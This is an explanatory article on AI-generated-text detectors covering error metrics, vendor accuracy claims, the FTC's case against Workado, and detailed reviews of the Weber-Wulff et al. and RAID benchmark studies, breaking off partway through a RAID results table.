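# Independent benchmarks of AI text detectors: Weber-Wulff et al. (2023) and RAID (2024)

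## What do detector vendors claim, and how can a claim be checked?

An AI text detector is a program that estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Demand for detectors grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because teachers and editors wanted to know whether the people submitting work had written it themselves. Turnitin, GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram all sell detectors, and vendors often advertise an accuracy of 99% or more. Sceptics usually respond by citing two independent studies. In *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, Weber-Wulff and colleagues (2023) tried 14 tools on documents prepared for the purpose and judged them "neither accurate nor reliable". In 2024, Liam Dugan and colleagues released RAID, a shared test set of more than six million texts.

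How far either study bears on an advertised figure depends on what the figure measures, and "accuracy" has several meanings in this field.

### From a text to a label

A detector gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and labels the text as AI-generated if the score is above a threshold. Some products use several thresholds. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) lists those for one version of Pangram's detector: a score up to 0.25 means human, 0.75 or more means AI, and the bands in between mean light and moderate AI assistance.

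A detector can score a text by measuring how predictable its words are. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a detector can run one over a finished text and record the probability of each word that actually came next. These probabilities are usually summarised as perplexity. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the text has a perplexity of 20. Generators, the language models that write AI text, tend to pick probable words, so low perplexity suggests that a text is AI-generated. But people also write predictable prose, and language models have more or less memorised some famous texts, so a detector can mislabel human writing as AI-generated. To guard against such errors, Pangram blocks any new version of its detector that labels the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated, according to Emi (2025) in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*.

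Trained classifiers learn from examples. A developer takes an existing language model, often a small one called RoBERTa, and trains it on many texts labelled human or AI until it can separate the two. The developer doesn't specify which features to use, so the classifier can learn accidental patterns in the data. Emi describes an early Pangram model that did very well on a large set of Wikipedia articles but badly on articles that staff had collected by hand. The model had learned to look for odd formatting in the phonetic spellings of names, which appeared in the human articles in the large set. Classifiers can also lag behind new generators until their developers retrain them, as Originality.ai acknowledges in its guide *Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It*.

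Commercial services may use either method or a mixture, and outsiders mostly have to trust the vendor's description. Originality.ai says it trains a language model on millions of human, mixed and AI texts. Pangram trains its model with a heavier penalty for errors on human texts than on AI texts. The customer submits a text and gets a label, perhaps with a percentage.

### Measuring the errors

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts that a detector labels as AI-generated. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of AI-generated texts that it fails to flag. Overall accuracy is the share of all texts that it labels correctly. *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, Adam and Cui's page on GPTZero's own tests, gives an example with 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI texts. A detector that flags 5 of the human texts and misses 10 of the AI texts has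 an FPR of 0.5%, a miss rate of 1% and an overall accuracy of 99.25%.

Raising the threshold for flagging an essay as AI-written reduces false accusations but lets more AI essays through. Suppose five human essays score 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and five AI essays score 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flags one human essay and misses one AI essay. With a threshold of 0.75, it flags no human essays but misses two AI essays.

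| Threshold | Human essays flagged (FPR) | AI essays missed (miss rate) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 80% |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 80% |

Overall accuracy is the same in every row, but a student's risk of having an unaided essay wrongly flagged as AI-written depends on which row the university picked.

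To compare detectors fairly, researchers therefore set each detector's threshold so that it flags the same share of human texts, say 5%, and then compare the share of AI texts each one catches. That second share is the detection rate at 5% FPR, which RAID calls "accuracy". In the toy example, the detection rate at 20% FPR is 80%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten essays above form 25 AI-human pairs, and the AI essay scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, also calls this measure "accuracy" in an article about commercial detectors. A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the very low FPRs that matter in a classroom,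 because AUROC covers every possible threshold. It is also hard for outsiders to compute. Originality.ai leaves it out of its comparisons because it cannot adjust competitors' thresholds, and some tools give no percentage.

### What a flag is worth

A teacher looking at a flagged essay wants to know how likely the flag is to be wrong. That depends on both the detector's error rates and the share of essays that are AI-written.

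Suppose a detector checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written. If it catches 90% of the AI essays and has a 5% false positive rate (FPR), it flags 90 AI essays and 45 of the 900 human ones. Its accuracy is 94.5%, but a third of its flags (45 of 135) are false. A program that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate. If the FPR were 1% and the detector still caught 90 AI essays, 9 of its 99 flags would be false.

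Test sets with equal numbers of human and AI texts make a detector's flags look more trustworthy than they would be where AI texts are less common. Adam and Cui used such sets to test an Originality.ai detector. It flagged 1.88% of human texts and caught 93.05% of AI texts, so about 98% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates, only about 85% would be correct if one essay in ten were written by AI.

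### How many texts a claim needs

Very low error rates take a lot of texts to establish. If a detector's true FPR is p, the chance that it flags none of n human texts is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. A detector that makes no errors on n human texts could therefore still have a true FPR as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. To support a claim of 1 false flag in 10,000, a vendor needs to test about 30,000 human texts without an error.

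Many tests are far smaller. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, reports a "zero false positive rate" for Pangram and GPTZero because neither flagged any of 200 human texts, but that result is compatible with a true FPR of 1.5%. Masrour and colleagues report 0% for 91 texts by non-native writers of English and 0% for 1,058 speeches. Under the same rule, the true rates could be as high as about 3.3% and 0.3%. Even 5,000 texts leave a wide range. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts, which gives a 95% interval for the true FPR of 0.0005% to 0.11%, or 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 900.

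The rule also assumes that the test texts are a random sample of the texts the detector will be used on. This matters because the FPR can vary widely with the type of text. Emi reports an FPR of 0.004% on academic essays and 0.23% on recipes, more than fifty times as high.

### What the vendors have claimed

Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, launched its AI detector in 2023 and promised a false positive rate below 1%. EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool* quotes the company as saying that it flags text only when it is "98 percent sure". That figure describes Turnitin's threshold for flagging text, not the detector's accuracy. Turnitin's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* repeats the promise of less than 1% without conditions.

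In May 2023 Turnitin narrowed the claim to documents with over 20% AI writing and raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words, as Schwartz and Riley noted, writing for teaching staff at the University of Denver. The 20% presumably refers to the share that the detector marks as AI, since a false positive by definition contains no AI writing. In that case, a human essay marked as 15% AI does not count against the figure. The FPR for single sentences is higher, about 4%, according to Chechitelli in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that the evidence for the document figure included 800,000 academic texts from before ChatGPT. That is plenty for measuring an FPR, but human texts cannot be used to measure how much AI writing the detector misses. Emi, who writes for a competitor,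 cites a later Turnitin figure of 0.51%.

Weber-Wulff and colleagues noted that GPTZero was one of four companies that claimed in 2023 to be the best on the market. Adam and Cui now report that GPTZero's detector has an overall accuracy of 99.76%, with a false positive rate of 0.08% and a miss rate of 0.4%. These figures are averages over four kinds of text, with 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts of each kind, and they count any label that indicates some AI content as "AI". The detector wrongly flagged 3 of the 4,000 human texts, and Pangram's flagged 4 in the same test. Three of the four sets are not public, though GPTZero offers researchers access. GPTZero's detector caught 91.8% of AI texts that had gone through paraphrasing tools or services that disguise AI writing.

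GPTZero advertises a detection rate of 95.7% at a 1% false positive rate on RAID, a dataset it did not build. This figure excludes RAID's attacks, which are automatic changes to the texts. The company says the rate is above 99% when it also leaves out discontinued generators such as GPT-3.5.

Originality.ai's guide includes a history of its releases. In February 2024 the company reported that accuracy on its hardest test set had risen from 90.2% to 98.8%, while the FPR had barely changed, from 2.9% to 2.8%. By September 2025 it was selling separate products at different points on the threshold trade-off: Lite, with an FPR of 0.5%, and Turbo, a line it recommended to customers who tolerate no AI text, with an FPR of 1.5%. It claims "99%+ accuracy" for versions 5.0 and 5.0 Max, released in October 2026. In the same guide, Originality.ai calls a single number without context "useless" and advises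 against disciplining students based on a detector's score alone.

Pangram makes the boldest claims. Its *Technical Report on High Accuracy AI-generated Text Detection*, from February 2024, gives 99.85% accuracy and an FPR of 0.19% on almost 2,000 documents. A year later Emi put the FPR at roughly 1 in 10,000, and described test sets of between 10,000 and 10 million texts. For version 3.0 the company claimed 99.98% accuracy. In its breakdown for human essays, published by the technology site The Decoder, the detector labelled 0.0064% as fully AI-generated and about 0.16% as having at least slight AI assistance. A university that forbids all AI help would have to count any such label on a human essay as a false positive, which makes the FPR about 25 times higher.

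Pangram 4 followed in July 2026. According to the company's figures in The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, it catches 99.66% of AI texts at an FPR of 0.0041%, about 1 in 24,000. Kharisma (2026) reports in *Pangram 4 review* that the tests covered a million English web texts and about 520,000 AI texts from 26 generators. At that FPR, a million texts would produce about 41 false flags, so the sample is large enough, but the figure may not carry over to other kinds of writing. Kharisma notes that it holds for long English texts in complete sentences, and that the detector missed 5.3% of AI texts in Urdu. On its *AI Detector* home page, Pangram summarizes its results as "99.9%+ Accuracy".

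Outsiders need access to a detector to check such figures. Adam and Cui complain that Turnitin restricts its detector to educators, and that another vendor, Copyleaks, blocked GPTZero's account over its testing.

### The FTC's case against Workado

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, acted against the detector vendor Workado, an Arizona company, over an accuracy figure. The FTC's *Complaint* gives Workado's former name as Content at Scale AI, so Workado is the company whose detector was among the 14 tools that Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested.

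Workado advertised that its detector could predict "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a text was human or AI-generated, and that it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the complaint, Workado did no training itself and used a free RoBERTa classifier that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from the students' test on academic text. Workado sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday prose, but did not test it on such text.

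The students tested the classifier on non-academic text. Its best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI texts. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it called the 53% an "accuracy rate" and said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". This confuses the share of AI texts caught with overall accuracy. A coin toss would also flag half of all human texts, and an overall accuracy of 74.5% is well above chance. The advertised figure was still far from the students' results on both measures.

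It is unclear whether Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested the same software. The detector was already online in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, so it can hardly have used a classifier trained on ChatGPT's output from the start. The complaint gives no date for the switch to that classifier.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025, which runs for 20 years, bars the company from making claims about a detector's effectiveness unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Workado must keep its test data, including the mix of human and AI texts and the reasons the data suit the expected use, and it must email its customers about the settlement. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC declined,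 saying the order already required evidence for any claim. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) also described a requirement to post a summary of that evidence on Workado's website, but the final order does not include it.

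## What did Weber-Wulff et al. find when they tested 14 tools?

Debora Weber-Wulff, a retired professor of computer science in Berlin, was already known for testing plagiarism software when ChatGPT appeared. In early 2023 she and seven colleagues, all members of a European working group on academic integrity, began a similar test of AI detectors. They wanted to know whether the tools could tell human writing from ChatGPT's, and whether translating, editing or paraphrasing a text affected the results.

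### The texts and the tools

The eight authors and a colleague from Slovakia each supplied six documents. The first was an essay of about 10,000 characters, written in English at undergraduate level in the writer's own field, such as history, linguistics or civil engineering. They wrote the second in another language (Bosnian, Czech, German, Latvian, Slovak, Spanish or Swedish) and put it through DeepL or Google Translate. The other four came from the February 2023 version of ChatGPT and had at least 2,000 characters each. The writers left two of these unchanged, edited one by hand by swapping in synonyms or reordering parts of sentences, and ran the last through the paraphrasing tool Quillbot on its default settings.

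None of the human texts had ever been online or attached to an email, which ruled out false flags on text that a language model had memorised in training. Using new texts also left no doubt about who wrote them, whereas the authorship of essays collected from websites can be hard to verify. But this method produced only 18 human and 36 AI-generated texts. Plagiarism Today's *Additional Challenges to Detecting AI Writing* (2023) called the study "fairly small".

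Weber-Wulff et al. found 18 candidate tools through Google and social media and dropped six, including two that no longer worked and one that required payment. The remaining 12 were free. Turnitin then offered the researchers a login, and they invited a second company, PlagiarismCheck, so that Turnitin would not be the only paid system. Both companies therefore knew the documents were test material, and the researchers caution that this may have affected the results.

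The two paid systems, Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck, also read whole documents, while many of the free tools accepted only part of a long essay. Writer, for example, had a limit of 1,500 characters. According to the preprint by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, the testers shortened texts that were too long by cutting whole sentences from the end. The human texts given to the two paid systems could therefore be several times as long as the AI texts, which makes the two groups of texts harder to compare.

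The group ran each of 54 texts through 14 tools, for a total of 756 tests. They tested the free tools between 7 and 28 March 2023, Turnitin in mid-April and PlagiarismCheck in early May. Some tools prompted users to rate their answers, but the testers declined because they did not want to supply training data.

### Five labels and four ways to score them

Most tools gave a percentage and four gave a verbal verdict, so the researchers converted every answer to a five-step scale. Scores below 20% AI counted as human, 20% to 40% as probably human, 40% to 60% as unclear, 60% to 80% as probably AI, and higher scores as AI. GPTZero had only three verdicts at the time, and the researchers counted the middle one, "may include parts written by AI", as probably AI. The scale treats all percentages alike, although Turnitin's percentage is the share of a document it marks as AI, while other tools give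 the likelihood that AI wrote the text.

There is no standard way to score a tool's answer of "probably". In the published paper, Weber-Wulff and colleagues say they use three scoring methods but report results for four, one of which was not in the preprint. The methods differ in how much credit a tool gets for a "probably" that leans toward the correct answer, and for answers that are unclear or wrong.

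| Scoring method | Credit for a correct "probably" | Credit for unclear or wrong answers | Turnitin's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | None | None | 76% |
| Binary inclusive | Full | None | 81% |
| Semi-binary | Half | None | 79% |
| Logarithmic | Half | From 1/16 (wrong) to 1/4 (unclear) | 81% |

For tools that give a percentage, binary scoring sets an effective threshold of 80% for AI texts, while inclusive scoring sets it at 60%. The choice of method greatly affects the scores of tools that rarely give their most confident ratings. Check For AI rated seven of the nine translated human texts as "low risk" and none as "very low risk", so it gets 0 out of 9 with binary scoring and 7 out of 9 with inclusive scoring.

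Weber-Wulff et al. write that all the tools scored below 80% and only five scored above 70%. This is true of the average over the four scoring methods, where Turnitin ranks first with about 79%, but Turnitin exceeds 80% under two of the methods. Its logarithmic score is above 80% only because that method gives points for wrong and unclear answers. Without the points for the ten AI texts Turnitin failed to flag, that score would equal its semi-binary score.

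Weber-Wulff et al. also write that the scoring method has almost no influence on the ranking. That was a fair description of the preprint, but not of the method they added later. DetectGPT is 11th under binary scoring and joint fourth under inclusive scoring, and GPTZero moves from joint eighth to third. Only Turnitin and Compilatio, the top two, and Content at Scale, in last place, keep their ranks under every scoring method.

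### Results by type of text

The table shows averages over all 14 tools. To count errors, the researchers assumed that a typical teacher would accuse a student after a verdict of "probably AI" but not after an unclear one. A "probably AI" verdict on a human text therefore counts as a false flag, and an unclear verdict on an AI text counts as a miss.

| Type of text | Correct under binary scoring | Errors |
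|---|---|---|
| Human, written in English | 94% | 2% falsely flagged |
| Human, machine-translated | 69% | 11% falsely flagged |
| ChatGPT, first text | 63% | 20% missed |
| ChatGPT, second text | 70% | 21% missed |
| ChatGPT, edited by hand | 30% | 52% missed |
| ChatGPT, paraphrased by Quillbot | 15% | 71% missed |

MIT Technology Review's *AI-text detection tools are really easy to fool* (2023) reported higher accuracy figures of 96% for human texts, 74% for ChatGPT texts and 42% for ChatGPT texts after slight changes. These figures come from the study's prose, which also gives 26% for paraphrased texts and describes all four as averages over every scoring method. But they match the average of only the semi-binary and logarithmic tables, the two methods that give half credit for a "probably".

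Six of the 14 tools falsely flagged at least one human text. Across all 14 tools, there were 17 false flags in 252 tests, 14 of them on translated texts. GPTZero made nine of the 17 and was the only tool to flag any of the essays written directly in English (three of nine).

Weber-Wulff et al. suspect that machine translation leaves traces of AI in a text, which is plausible because the translation program chooses the English words. Whether it is a mistake to flag a translated text depends on whether the teacher allows translation software. Weber-Wulff et al. count it as a mistake, and warn that students who write in their own language and translate their work could face false accusations.

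*CEAID* (2025), a benchmark of detectors for Central European languages, cites this result as a reason to run detectors on texts in their original language instead of translating them into English first. The support is indirect, because Weber-Wulff and colleagues did not run the untranslated originals through any detector, and their English essays were different texts from the translated ones.

The tools missed AI-generated text far more often than they flagged human writing as AI-generated. Excluding Content at Scale, which flagged nothing, lowers the average miss rate from 21% to 15% for unedited ChatGPT texts, but only from 71% to 69% for paraphrased ones. Paraphrasing with Quillbot took no skill and made ChatGPT's text harder to detect than editing by hand did.

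Weber-Wulff et al. describe the hand-edited texts as "almost undetectable", which is too strong for texts that the tools flagged 48% of the time. Some writers rewrote their text heavily and others changed only a few words, so the 52% miss rate does not correspond to any particular amount of editing. For a text that a person has partly rewritten, "probably AI" is arguably the best answer a tool can give, but binary scoring counts it as wrong.

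### Results by tool

| Tool | Accuracy, binary | Accuracy, inclusive | Human texts flagged (of 18) | AI texts missed (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | 76% | 81% | 0 | 10 |
| Compilatio | 74% | 80% | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Output Detector | 72% | 74% | 2 | 12 |
| Crossplag | 69% | 70% | 3 | 13 |
| Go Winston | 67% | 74% | 0 | 12 |
| Check For AI | 59% | 74% | 1 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 59% | 74% | 0 | 13 |
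| GPTZero | 54% | 78% | 9 | 3 |
| OpenAI Text Classifier | 54% | 70% | 0 | 16 |
| Writer | 50% | 61% | 1 | 19 |
| DetectGPT | 46% | 74% | 0 | 13 |
| Writeful GPT Detector | 43% | 65% | 1 | 18 |
| PlagiarismCheck | 39% | 63% | 0 | 19 |
| Content at Scale | 33% | 33% | 0 | 36 |

Most of the tools leaned towards classifying texts as human-written. Weber-Wulff et al. think the vendors probably did this on purpose, and prefer this bias in a university, where a false accusation does more harm than a missed case of cheating. GPTZero leaned towards classifying texts as AI-written. It missed only three AI texts and caught eight of the nine that had gone through Quillbot, while no other tool caught more than four. But it also flagged six of the nine translated human texts, so a flag from GPTZero was little help in telling whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text before software reworked it.

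Content at Scale labelled 25 of the 36 AI texts as human or probably human and gave unclear scores to the other 11. Its maker, later renamed Workado, advertised 98.3% accuracy, though perhaps for different software.

### How much can 54 texts show?

Two thirds of the texts were AI-generated, so a program that always answered "AI" would be right on 36 of 54 texts, or 67%. That beats nine of the 14 tools and ties with Go Winston under binary scoring, but beats only four under inclusive scoring. A program that always answered "human" would get 33%, the same as Content at Scale. Neither program would be useful, and the comparison is less informative about the tools than about overall accuracy, which depends on the mix of texts.

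Under inclusive scoring, Turnitin labelled all 18 human texts and 26 of the 36 AI texts correctly, an accuracy of 81%. With the same error rates, it would be 86% accurate if half the texts were human and 97% accurate if nine in ten were. Half of the AI texts in the study had also been edited or paraphrased. On the 27 documents that had not been translated, edited or paraphrased, Turnitin made no errors under inclusive scoring, and seven of the 14 tools, including Turnitin, got at least 25 right. The "below 80%" result therefore applies to a deliberately hard set of texts and does not directly contradict vendors' claims of higher accuracy on ordinary ones.

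The study doesn't confirm such claims either. Turnitin flagged none of the 18 human texts, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, its true false positive rate (FPR) could still have been about 15%. To confirm the rate of less than 1% that the company promised, the study would have needed about 300 human texts with no false flags.

GPTZero wrongly flagged nine human texts, which is enough to show a problem, at least with texts like these. The 95% interval for its false positive rate runs from about 26% to 74%, far above anything a university could accept. However, Weber-Wulff et al. are wrong to write that half of GPTZero's positive classifications would be false accusations. GPTZero flagged 50% of the human texts, and those nine false flags made up 21% of the 42 texts it flagged in all.

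Even the 21% depends on the share of texts that are AI-written. If only one essay in ten were AI-written, 83% of the flags from a detector with GPTZero's error rates would be false. But all nine false flags were the weaker verdict, "may include parts written by AI". GPTZero gave its strongest verdict to 20 texts, all written by ChatGPT. A teacher who acted only on that verdict would have accused nobody falsely but missed 16 of the 36 AI texts.

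The averages across tools also rest on less evidence than they seem to. The 11% for translated texts comes from 126 tests, in which all 14 tools checked the same nine documents, so one or two unusual documents could have changed the result for several tools at once.

The tools were not always consistent. Check For AI rated one document as low risk and, five days later, as high risk. The writers had made the two sets of plain ChatGPT texts in the same way, so the results should have been similar, but under binary scoring DetectGPT got two of the nine right in one set and eight in the other. Most of that gap disappears when "probably AI" counts as correct. The researchers looked for a mistake of their own, uploaded some documents again and got different values. They did not study repeatability systematically.

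### Conclusions and replies

Weber-Wulff and colleagues concluded that the tools they tested "should not be used in academic settings". Elsewhere, however, they allow that a detector's report can give teachers a hint, provided that teachers talk to the student and do not rely on the report alone. They recommend that universities focus on prevention, by teaching students how to use AI properly and by assessing how a piece of work develops as well as the final product.

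Part of their case is that a detector gives an accused student no evidence to examine or rebut, just a score or a sentence such as "likely written by AI". A plagiarism checker also makes mistakes, but it can show the source that a passage matches, and a teacher can compare the two. This objection would apply even to a much more accurate detector, although a flag from a tool with a very low and well-established FPR would be a better reason to ask questions.

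Weber-Wulff et al. acknowledge that they tested only English texts and did not look at computer code separately. They also did not test texts that students write by going back and forth with an AI, which they expect to be the more typical practice. They see no reason to think the tools would do better on such mixed texts. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told MIT Technology Review that it would have helped to include generators other than ChatGPT.

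Two vendors replied in the same article, and neither disputed the measured error rates. Compilatio said its tool only points out suspect passages, which schools and teachers must check by other means, such as questioning the student. Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, said her company's detector alerts teachers to AI writing but does not decide whether a student has cheated. GPTZero did not immediately respond. The two replies put the responsibility on teachers, but Weber-Wulff and colleagues report that, in their experience, a large group of academics simply believe the tools' output.

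Researchers disagreed about how bad the results were. Weber-Wulff told the magazine that the tools "don't work". Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought many were not very accurate but "not all a complete disaster". He pointed to Turnitin, which detected some AI text and had few false positives. The table supports him on this point, though the evidence on false positives comes from only 18 human texts. Vitomir Kovanović of the University of South Australia thought teachers should stop trying to detect AI and set work in which using it is not a problem.

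Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, cite the study as an example of independent work that is "out of date" and covers tools with "antiquated techniques". This is clearly true of some of the 14 tools. Mozilla Foundation's *Who wrote that?* recounts that OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy". The GPT-2 Output Detector was built for a generator from 2019, and DetectGPT's verdicts also referred to GPT-2. But the GPT-2 Output Detector came third under binary scoring, ahead of most of the newer tools, so age alone did not explain the poor results in 2023. GPTZero is still on the market, and Jabarian and Imas tested it as one of three leading commercial detectors, but its vendor has changed the software since Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested it in March 2023.

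## How does RAID test detectors, and what did it find in 2024?

Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested detectors on 36 AI texts, all from ChatGPT. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, and seven colleagues built RAID to test how well detectors work across many generators and many kinds of writing. They collected public human texts and used software to produce the rest, so their test set was more than 100,000 times as large.

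### Building the dataset

RAID starts from 14,971 human texts in eight domains: research paper abstracts, book summaries, BBC news, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia introductions. Each domain has almost 2,000 texts, except film reviews, with 1,143, and none covers student essays. Dugan and colleagues limited the abstracts to 2023 or later so that the generators could not have memorised them, but set no date limit for the other domains.

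RAID gave the title of each human text to 11 generators. Six were chat models: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the chat versions of Llama 2, Mistral, MPT and Cohere. The prompt asked these to write, for example, the body of a BBC news article with that title. The other five (GPT-2, GPT-3 and the non-chat versions of Mistral, MPT and Cohere) had to continue an opening line that introduced the full text of such an article. The prompts used only the title of the human text and did not specify a length or style.

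The generators also ran with different decoding settings, the rules for picking each next word. A generator gives every possible next word i a score xᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ / (T·θᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / (T·θⱼ))

T is the temperature. As T approaches 0, the top-scoring word gets all the probability and the generator always picks it, which is called greedy choice. RAID also uses random sampling with T = 1, where the generator draws words according to their probabilities and so sometimes picks a less likely one. θ is the repetition penalty and equals 1 for every word when repetition isn't penalized. To penalize repetition, RAID sets θ to 1.2 for words already in the text, which lowers any positive scores they have.

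Suppose a generator is choosing between three words at T = 1, and "river" has already appeared.

| Next word | Score | Probability | Score with penalty | Probability with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 3.0 | 53% | 2.5 | 41% |
| stream | 2.7 | 39% | 2.7 | 50% |
| canal | 1.0 | 7% | 1.0 | 9% |

A greedy choice would be "river" without the penalty and "stream" with it. The penalty makes the generator less likely to use its most probable words, which many detectors look for. Developers who run their own models can set such a penalty, but users of ordinary chatbots normally cannot.

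RAID uses all four combinations of settings with its six open models, which anyone can download and run. With the five closed models from OpenAI and Cohere, it uses only greedy choice and random sampling, without a repetition penalty, because OpenAI's penalty follows a different formula and Cohere did not document how its penalty works.

Each title therefore has 6 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 34 AI texts and one human text. Dugan and colleagues also made 11 altered versions of each text, using automatic changes that they call attacks. Including the unaltered version, each text has 12 versions, so the 14,971 titles give 35 × 12 × 14,971 = 6,287,820 texts. The published scores leave out the altered human texts, which number about 165,000.

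### A hidden test set and a public leaderboard

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) labels most of its texts as human or AI, so developers can also use them for training. The test set is about a tenth as large, and its labels are hidden. To appear on the public leaderboard, developers run their detector on the test set and submit the scores, which a program compares with the hidden labels. Vendors can take part without handing over their software, but the organisers have to trust that the scores came from the product on sale.

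In *Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (Pappas, 2024), Dugan said he hoped the leaderboard would encourage transparency. He said Originality.ai had contacted the team soon after the release, entered its detector and begun using RAID to find and fix weaknesses. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition on RAID's data, several entries caught more than 99% of AI texts at a 5% false positive rate (FPR), though by then developers could train on RAID. The repository has since grown to more than 10 million texts and now includes computer code and news in Czech and German.

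### The same false positive rate for every detector

Dugan and colleagues tested 12 detectors. Eight were free research tools, and four were commercial: GPTZero, Winston, ZeroGPT and Originality.ai's detector (called Originality in RAID). For each detector, they looked for the threshold that flags 5% of the 14,971 human texts (about 749) and measured the detection rate at that threshold.

RAID set a separate threshold for each domain. RADAR, a classifier trained against a model that paraphrases text to evade detection, needed a threshold of 0.016 for recipes and 0.997 for film reviews to keep its false positive rate at 5%. At those thresholds, it caught 88% of AI recipes but only 14% of AI reviews, because it gave human reviews such high scores. A single threshold for all domains would have flagged far more than 5% of human texts in some domains and far fewer in others.

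Customers usually get the vendor's own threshold, which is the same for every type of text. In RAID, GPTZero's threshold had to be between 0.03 and 0.13 for it to flag 5% of human texts. At 0.5, a more usual threshold, it flagged no human texts, but it would also have missed more AI texts. At that same threshold, a RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers flagged 15.8% of human texts, and FastDetectGPT, which compares a text's words with other words a language model might have chosen, flagged 23.2%.

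Some of the published figures for default thresholds are unreliable. For Originality, RAID reports an overall FPR of 0.17% at a threshold of 0.75. It also reports that a stricter threshold of 0.938 flags 5% of the human Wikipedia texts, which alone would be about 0.66% of all human texts. These figures can't both be right, because the looser threshold should flag at least as many texts as the stricter one.

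An FPR of 5% is also much higher than vendors advertise. Dugan and colleagues found that many of the detectors hardly worked at low FPRs.

### Results on unaltered texts

| Detector | Type | AI texts caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | Commercial | 85.0% |
| Binoculars | Open, measures predictability | 79.6% |
| FastDetectGPT | Open, measures predictability | 73.6% |
| Winston | Commercial | 71.0% |
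| RADAR | Open, trained classifier | 70.9% |
| GPTZero | Commercial | 66.5% |
| ZeroGPT | Commercial | 65.5% (at a higher FPR) |
| GLTR | Open, measures predictability | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa base, trained on GPT-2 | Open, trained classifier | 59.1% |
| RoBERTa large, trained on GPT-2 | Open, trained classifier | 56.7% |
| RoBERTa base, trained on ChatGPT | Open, trained classifier | 44.8% |
| LLMDet | Open, measures predictability | 35.0% |

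Winston's vendor claimed 99.98% accuracy, the highest claim for any detector in the test. ZeroGPT's result cannot be compared with the others because Dugan and colleagues could not get its overall FPR below 16.9%. Even at the strictest setting they found, it flagged about half of the human-written recipes and Wikipedia texts.

Binoculars did well for a free tool that was not trained on labelled examples. It divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how improbable one language model's predictions are according to a very similar model. This is meant to correct for subjects on which any text would have high perplexity.

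The averages depend heavily on RAID's mix of generators. GPTZero caught 99.4% of texts from ChatGPT and 97.1% from GPT-4, but only 28.9% from the base model Mistral and 24.8% from the base model MPT. ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote just 4 of the 34 AI texts for each title, so GPTZero's strong results on them have little effect on its average of 66.5%. The results for individual generators would have been more useful than the average to a teacher worried about ChatGPT essays in 2024 or a moderator looking for spam from open models.

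Detectors generally did best on generators like those in their training data. The larger RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 caught 96% of GPT-2's texts but only 34% of GPT-4's. Chris Callison-Burch, Dugan's supervisor, told Pappas that detectors trained on ChatGPT were "mostly useless" on text from other models such as Llama. But in RAID, the classifier trained on ChatGPT caught at least 75% of the texts from the open chat models, including Llama, when there was no repetition penalty. It caught only 15% of the texts from base models with random sampling.

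Decoding settings also had a large effect. The table gives detection rates at 5% FPR for the six open generators (three chat models and three base models).

| Generators | Detector | Greedy | Greedy with penalty | Random | Random with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Originality | 98.6% | 86.3% | 97.7% | 72.5% |
| Chat | Binoculars | 99.9% | 86.6% | 99.7% | 60.6% |
| Chat | GPTZero | 98.8% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 82.5% |
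| Chat | Average of all 12 | 88.9% | 70.3% | 85.0% | 49.6% |
| Base | Originality | 99.9% | 64.1% | 89.0% | 51.2% |
| Base | Binoculars | 99.9% | 62.3% | 72.4% | 0.6% |
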